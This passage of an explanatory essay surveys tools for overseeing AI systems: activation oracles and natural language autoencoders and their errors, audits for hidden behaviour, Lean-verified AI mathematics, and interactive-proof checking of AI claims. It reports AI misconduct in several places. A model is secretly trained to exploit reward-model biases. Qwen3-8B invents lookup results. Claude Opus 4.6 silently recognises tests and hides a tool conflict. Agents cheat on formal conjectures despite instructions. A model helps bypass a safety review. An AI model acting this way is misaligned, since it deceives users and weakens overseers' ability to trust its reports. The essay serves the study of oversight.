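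A related tool, the activation oracle, answers specific questions about an activation. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested it on models that other researchers had trained to give clues to a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading internal activity. On a task with hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%.

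But a question can itself suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording questions changed their oracles' scores by up to about 10%, and that the oracles gave confident but made-up answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that an oracle may just reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, in which case an overseer would learn little more than by reading the text.

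### Errors in the descriptions

Claims about the text the model was reading are the easiest to check, because researchers can compare them with the text itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the autoencoder made false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly the same throughout training. It was more reliable on general themes than on details, and its claims were more likely to be true when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

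*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives an example from a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The text announced a university Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The description correctly identified a Korean-language event at an American university, but placed it at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago.

Penalising false claims throughout training made the descriptions vaguer. For the Korean event, the new description mentioned only an academic event in a "likely university setting". Applying the penalty briefly at the end of training worked better, making the claims more accurate and the descriptions only slightly vaguer.

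Claims about what the model knows or intends are harder to check, so Bazzani and Mossing created situations in which they knew the truth. In one test, Qwen3-8B had to look up a fact or check a status, but the information was unavailable. The researchers kept the cases in which it reliably invented a result without saying so. In these cases, some descriptions of its activity contained phrases such as "mock license records". The test wrongly flagged only about 1% of the cases in which Qwen3-8B had not invented anything. But the results varied too much between training runs for the researchers to use the test to compare versions of the autoencoder.

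Another test was closer to that of Chen and colleagues. Qwen3-8B was given 30 questions with the correct option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. When it got the last question wrong, an AI judge used the autoencoder's description to estimate whether the square had misled it. Performance on this test stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of the changes to the method clearly helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have answered without the square, which someone would need to know to tell whether the square caused the error.

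### Whether a description explains behaviour

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training objective is wrong for this purpose. A description only has to identify an activation for it to be reconstructed, just as "the house with the green door" may be enough to find a house without revealing what happens inside. A description could therefore lead to a good reconstruction while misdescribing what the activation does.

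Some researchers prefer tests in which they change something inside the model and see whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. In one such experiment, a model answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced an internal feature they had identified for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar with a rhyme. The autoencoder's description of an activation suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end a line with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the activation, and applied that change to the model. The model then switched to a rhyme with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time. The result shows that the activation affects the rhyme,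 but it doesn't confirm every claim in the description. Šekrst and Geld also object that the change itself carries the content of the edit into the model.

The best test so far of whether these tools identify causes is *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find its cause. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short program containing the function randomNum(max, min), answering that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9 when it returns numbers from 2 to 11. The model got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the two parameters a and b, so the original names had caused the error.

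Karvonen and colleagues then gave an AI agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. The agent was no more accurate with activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or an older method than when it only read the conversation. The result was the same for two models under study and three families of agent. Three of the four researchers had also worked on Anthropic's autoencoder, so hostility to the method is unlikely to explain the negative result.

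The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, only 0.6% of cases included an explicit statement that this part of the prompt caused it. The agents could only read the model's activity, because changing it would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. The tools might therefore be more useful alongside experiments than in place of them.

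Models may have no special insight into their own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on the results of experiments that tested how edits affected their behaviour. Each model became better at predicting these effects on itself, but a different model trained on the same results predicted them just as well. The researchers also trained models to write open-ended explanations of their behaviour. These explanations helped weaker AI readers predict the results but misled stronger ones with specific claims that were often wrong.

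### What the descriptions uncovered in audits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the autoencoder helps AI agents find hidden behaviour in a model. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had secretly trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Agents with the autoencoder could find the root cause of the behaviour without access to the training data, which the team had not reliably seen agents do with earlier tools. But they didn't find significantly more of the individual biases. When agents could search the documents that had taught the model about the biases, ordinary text search worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

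Researchers have also used the method in real audits. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user was a native speaker of that language. This led researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language.

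The investigators might have found the fault without the autoencoder. Karvonen and colleagues examined the published case studies and report that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Investigators would still have to pick out the right guess from other possibilities and confirm it, so the autoencoder's descriptions may have saved time. Researchers would need to compare investigators with and without these descriptions to show that they help people find things they would otherwise miss.

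In ten of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had descriptions suggesting that Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested. In seven of those ten, it never said so in its output. These signs became more common when researchers strengthened an internal pattern associated with testing, and generally less common when they made the prompts more realistic. But the findings are hard to confirm because, as Šekrst and Geld point out, a pattern representing artificial-looking prompts would produce the same results even if the model had no belief about being tested.

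### True reasons and right answers

A model can faithfully explain how it reached a wrong answer. In Young's experiment, every hint pointed to an option that the answer key listed as wrong, so the 7,161 answers with a faithful trace were all wrong, apart from any errors in the key. A reader who trusted an answer because the model acknowledged the hint would have been misled nearly every time. The acknowledgement is useful only if the reader then asks whether the hint is right.

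An unfaithful explanation can also accompany a right answer. In another of Anthropic's tests, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoder's descriptions and a separate analysis indicated that the model had worked out the answer while reading the question, but the user would naturally have assumed that it came from the tool. Young also cites a logic-puzzle experiment by Cornish and Rogers, in which R1 acknowledged 95% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

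Someone who only wants a correct sum can check the arithmetic and ignore the model's reasons. The real reasons matter more when a correct answer could still serve someone else's purpose, or when knowing them would help people predict what the model will do next time. For example, an assistant that ignores a faulty tool without telling anyone may later ignore a working one.

### Testing for a hidden commission

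The hint test can detect the influence of the booking site's hidden commission even if the assistant never mentions it. An auditor could send the assistant 100 requests with the higher commission attached to hotel A, then the same 100 with it attached to hotel B, changing nothing else. If the assistant recommends A 80 times in the first set and 35 times in the second, the commission is influencing its recommendations, even if its explanations are accurate.

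This comparison shows a bias across many answers, but not which of the 80 travellers would have received a different recommendation without the commission, or whether the assistant intended to mislead anyone. It does show travellers whether money changed the advice, which the explanation leaves unclear.

The auditor also has to suspect the right cause, and some of the causes Karvonen and colleagues found were far from obvious. In one case, a model helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review because of an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". Their automated investigator tried 5 to 15 edits for each behaviour, at a cost of about $1 to $2, so a company could afford to test many possible influences. Travellers can't run such tests if the commission appears only in instructions that the site controls. They would have to rely on the site, or on a regulator with access to the assistant,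 to run the test and publish the results.

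## Mathematical proofs checked without being fully understood

A hidden commission matters to a traveller because she can't easily check that the recommended hotel is the best one. A complete mathematical proof, however, settles whether a theorem is true, whatever led its author to it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Even specialists find some of them unreadable. But for many results, OpenAI also published a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A mathematician can then be confident that a theorem is true without understanding why.

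Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. OpenAI describes the collection as raw research data, not polished papers. If each family has one main result, about 216 of the 372 have no Lean proof.

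### What Lean checks

In Lean, an author writes the theorem as a formal statement, then writes the proof in code. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and a few basic axioms. Fluent wording doesn't affect this check, and a single wrong sign is enough to make a proof fail it.

Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a step they haven't proved, so readers need to confirm that no such gaps remain. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten other results with Lean proofs, and Quartz (2026) reports that the files contained no "sorry".

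However, the kernel can't tell whether the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, mathematicians believe, but haven't proved, that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13. A correct way to write this is:

> For every whole number N, there is a prime p greater than N such that p + 2 is also prime.

Suppose someone writes this instead (whole numbers start at 0 in both versions):

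> For every whole number N, there is a whole number p such that, if p is greater than N, then p and p + 2 are both prime.

The second version is trivial to prove using p = 0, which is never greater than N. In logic, an "if" sentence counts as true whenever its condition is false, so p = 0 works for every N. Lean would rightly accept this one-line proof, but it proves nothing about pairs of primes.

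A reader can find this mistake without looking at the proof, because it is in the statement. Lean's main advantage for an overseer is that she only has to read the statement and the definitions it relies on, instead of following hundreds of pages of argument. In research mathematics, though, those definitions can be long and technical, and a small slip in one can turn a hard problem into an easy one.

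Non-specialists may be unable to tell how well a formal proof matches the informal one. In an article on a collection of unsolved conjectures, dlscience reports that Lean accepted four of six AI-written formal proofs, but the researchers hesitated to say how well these proofs matched the informal versions because they were not experts. An AI system may also look for loopholes. According to The Next Web, DeepMind ran 100 agents on 71 formal conjectures and found that 14% cheated, despite instructions not to.

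### A formal proof that didn't match its paper

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and another 17 hours were needed to formalise and verify it.

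According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof does not match the paper. Hansen thinks the mismatch is unlikely to be fatal, because the Lean code seems to contain a real solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

If Hansen is right, the theorem is true, but Lean has not checked the argument that people can read. The paper could therefore contain an error, just as a post-hoc explanation of a right answer can. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem holds can ignore this, but a mathematician who hopes to reuse the paper's method on another problem would be relying on the unchecked argument.

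Lean also doesn't show that a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, corrected him. "Open" on the site means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. The claim of a discovery would still have been wrong even with a valid formal proof of each result.

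People must also decide whether a true and new theorem is worth knowing. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his area. He considered seven relevant and found only one with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

### The manuscripts without formal proofs

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims and assumptions. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, whereas Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found the problems in an internal audit.

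Lean would have rejected the faulty step, so formalizing the argument would have exposed the error before publication. Seventeen manuscripts, 2.4% of the total, have been withdrawn or revised, but the error rate is unknown because nobody has yet checked the rest with equal care. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable. Infobae reports that he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is mainly worried about the more than half that have no Lean proof.

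Without a formal proof, mathematicians have to check a result by reading it, and some manuscripts are very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Experts in this position are not much better off than the high-school graduates who judged exam solutions in Palod and colleagues' experiment, because both groups have an explanation they can't use to verify the answer.

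Asking another AI system doesn't solve this problem by itself. When Lee asked ChatGPT about the manuscripts, it called at least one of the best-known results "a serious hallucination", but someone would have to check that verdict too.

The August release was easier to trust. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI states that its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, and that it takes responsibility for their correctness. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first in October too. OpenAI plans to add more formal proofs. If it also reported how many of the model's written proofs failed when it tried to formalise them, readers could roughly estimate how many of the remaining ones are wrong, although the proofs that are hardest to formalise may also be the least reliable.

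On 26 October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework physicists use to describe the universe, is mathematically sound. Outsiders can't check the 1,147-page proof because, according to Hindustan Times, OpenAI has kept it private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee has said it wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it.

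### Questioning an AI as an interactive proof

Few people will ever write a question in Lean. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) ask when a person could safely accept an AI's claim by questioning the AI instead. They start from interactive proofs, a theory from the 1980s in which a powerful prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true. They replace the original theory's verifier, which never makes a mistake, with a person who sometimes does.

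They want the procedure to have soundness and completeness, the two properties Kirchner and colleagues trained models towards, but with limits they can derive mathematically from how the person checks. Soundness means that the person accepts false claims at a rate below a small, chosen level, whatever the AI does to persuade them. Completeness means that the person accepts correct claims at a rate above a high, chosen level, as long as the AI answers honestly. These limits are stricter than the averages that experiments report, because the soundness limit has to hold for every false claim, including one the AI has chosen because people tend to believe it.

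The procedure works as follows:

1. The AI makes a claim, which neither side can change afterwards.
2. The person chooses something to check, and the AI supplies the details.
3. The person carries out the check. If it fails, she rejects the claim at once.
4. If it passes, her evidence for the claim grows by an amount that depends on how good the check is.
5. She accepts the claim when the evidence reaches a threshold she set at the start. If she runs out of time first, she rejects it.

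Suppose an AI plans a conference and claims the schedule has no conflicts. The organiser asks whether a speaker, Lee, can attend both her sessions. One runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and the other from 10:15 to 10:45, so the check fails, however convincing the AI's reply is.

The organiser could also ask why the AI arranged the day this way. A clear and sensible answer might help her decide what to check next, but it isn't evidence that the schedule has no conflicts. A check counts as evidence only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it, whatever the AI answers. Asking for an explanation doesn't meet this standard, because an AI can give an equally sensible answer about a schedule with a conflict in it. Readers in many of the earlier experiments treated a good explanation as evidence.

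This is also why the organiser should choose some of her checks at random. If the AI could predict which sessions she would look at, it could make sure that only those were right.

### Checking a matrix product

The matrix example in Zhang and colleagues' paper shows how strong a few random checks can be. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two large ones takes a lot of arithmetic. Suppose an AI claims that the product of matrices A and B is C. A person can test this without redoing the multiplication by picking a random list r of zeros and ones and comparing A(Br) with Cr. If AB equals C, the two always agree.

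Here is a small case in which the AI has got the last number of C wrong (it should be 12):

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [2 0; 1 3], C = [4 6; 10 13]

(The semicolon separates the top row from the bottom row.)

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | Fail |
| (1, 1) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | Fail |

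The false product passes for half of the possible lists, and no wrong product of any size can pass for more than half. Each wrong number in C is multiplied by one entry of r. Changing that entry from 0 to 1 changes the difference between A(Br) and Cr, so the two can't be equal both before and after the change. Of every two lists that differ only in that entry, at least one therefore exposes the error.

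A false product passes one check with a probability of at most 1/2, and five independent checks with a probability of at most 1/32, or about 3%. Checking saves more work when the matrices are larger. For 20 by 20 matrices, five checks take 11,700 additions and multiplications, compared with 15,600 for computing the full product. For 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, five checks take less than a sixtieth as many operations as the full product.

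People make mistakes, though, even when a computer does the arithmetic. Let c be the probability that the person carries out a check correctly, and q the highest probability that a false claim passes a correct check. Zhang and colleagues assume the worst, which is that every botched check lets a false claim through. The probability that a false claim passes one check is then at most

1 − c(1 − q).

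For the matrix check, q is 1/2, so if c is 98%, the result is 51% instead of 50%. A botched check can also make a true claim fail. Even if the AI always supplies the right details, the probability that a true claim passes all n checks could be as low as 0.98ⁿ.

| Number of checks | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 98% |
| 4 | 6.8% | 92.2% |
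| 5 | 3.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 1.8% | 88.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 81.7% |

Each additional check makes a false claim less likely to pass but gives the person another chance to reject a true one by mistake. If she wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones, five is the only number of checks that meets both targets. In practice, a sensible person would repeat a failed check before rejecting the claim. This would prevent many mistaken rejections, but she would need to recalculate the guarantee, because repeating a check also gives a false claim a second chance to pass.

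Zhang and colleagues also compare five random checks with having the person carry out the full multiplication. By their figures, the five checks meet both targets and the full multiplication doesn't, because the person is more likely to make a mistake in one demanding task. But they assumed a figure for how demanding the full multiplication is, and they show that halving it would let the full multiplication meet both targets too. The example shows that smaller checks could be safer, but it doesn't establish that they are safer for real people.

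### One flaw in a long list

Random checks are much weaker when each one covers only a small part of the claim. Suppose a schedule has 20 entries and one is wrong. An organiser who checks one entry at random has a 5% chance of finding the flaw. If she keeps drawing at random, with repeats allowed, her chance of missing it after n draws is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% only after 59 draws. Checking all 20 entries once would take about a third of the time and find the flaw for certain, provided she made no mistakes. Skipping entries she has already checked helps, but she would still miss the flaw 5% of the time after 19 checks.

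The matrix check is more likely to catch a single error because every number in C has a one-in-two chance of affecting the result of each check. At least half of the possible checks therefore catch one wrong number, while only one in 20 catches one wrong entry in the schedule.

Zhang and colleagues' own schedule has ten sessions but must meet 100 requirements, such as no speaker being in two places at once. If the organiser carries out 90% of her checks correctly, she needs 332 random checks to bring the risk of accepting a schedule with one flaw below 5%. If she makes only a fifth of her checks at random and uses the rest to follow up on the AI's answers, she needs 1,663 checks in total. Her follow-up questions may well be good at finding problems, but the guarantee excludes their contribution because nobody knows how large it is.

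Checking all 100 requirements once is far quicker, but if she misjudges one in ten, she has about a 10% chance of missing a single flaw.

Random checks are better for estimating how common errors are. If an assistant has filled in thousands of invoices and 59 random ones are all correct, the owner can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% are wrong. The same sample size works for 2,000 invoices or 200,000. Mathematicians could likewise choose some of the manuscripts that have no Lean proof at random and referee them thoroughly. So far they have mostly picked the papers that interest them, which helps them find important results but gives a poor estimate of how many papers are wrong. Refereeing 59 papers would also be a huge job, since experts can take months or years to review a major result, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming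 Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

### Simulations without people

Zhang and colleagues tested their procedure in simulations, not on people. One AI model answered multiple-choice questions, and a second questioned it before accepting or rejecting its answer. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, and from Humanity's Last Exam, which is more difficult. In the table, an answer counts as accepted only if the first model never changed it.

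| Answering model, questioning model | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **GPQA Diamond** | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 101 of 151 (67%) | 7 of 47 (15%) |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 83 of 153 (54%) | 2 of 45 (4%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 109 of 190 (57%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| **Humanity's Last Exam** | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 of 96 (25%) | 134 of 417 (32%) |
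| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 158 of 215 (73%) | 110 of 298 (37%) |

On the science questions, two of the three pairs separated right answers from wrong ones well, and the third produced too few wrong answers to tell. On the harder exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest it may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood.

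In another test, they told Sonnet the right answer to each science question and had it defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 6% of these wrong answers, or 9% when Sonnet was also told to keep up a convincing defence against a smaller model. Haiku accepted more of Sonnet's honest mistakes (15%), probably because those came from questions that were difficult for both models, while the deliberate ones covered the whole set.

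These results don't test the mathematical guarantees, because the questioning models chose their own questions and decided when to accept an answer, without any check that had a known chance of failing. The results are closer to those on AI judges in consultancy. To test the theory, researchers would need to have people carry out specified checks and record how often those people make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues propose this but have not done it.

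### Questions with nothing to check

Many everyday questions don't fit this method. Zhang and colleagues exclude personal preferences, creative work and contested judgments, because these have no agreed right answer. Someone who asks whether to leave a job, or which of two cover letters sounds warmer, has no check that is likely to catch a wrong answer. They also exclude questions whose evidence is out of reach, such as whether a mortgage borrower will repay.

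Other questions can be checked in principle but not by the person asking. A patient could confirm that the trials an AI cites for a treatment exist, but she may not be able to tell whether they were well designed. Zhang and colleagues add that an AI could answer every question accurately and still present the details in a way that makes the person more likely to make mistakes. Their guarantee holds only if the person's error rate stays low even then, which nobody has measured.

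A passed check also supports only the claim it tests. A traveller who confirms the price and cancellation terms of the hotel that pays the commission still has no evidence that it is the best hotel for her.
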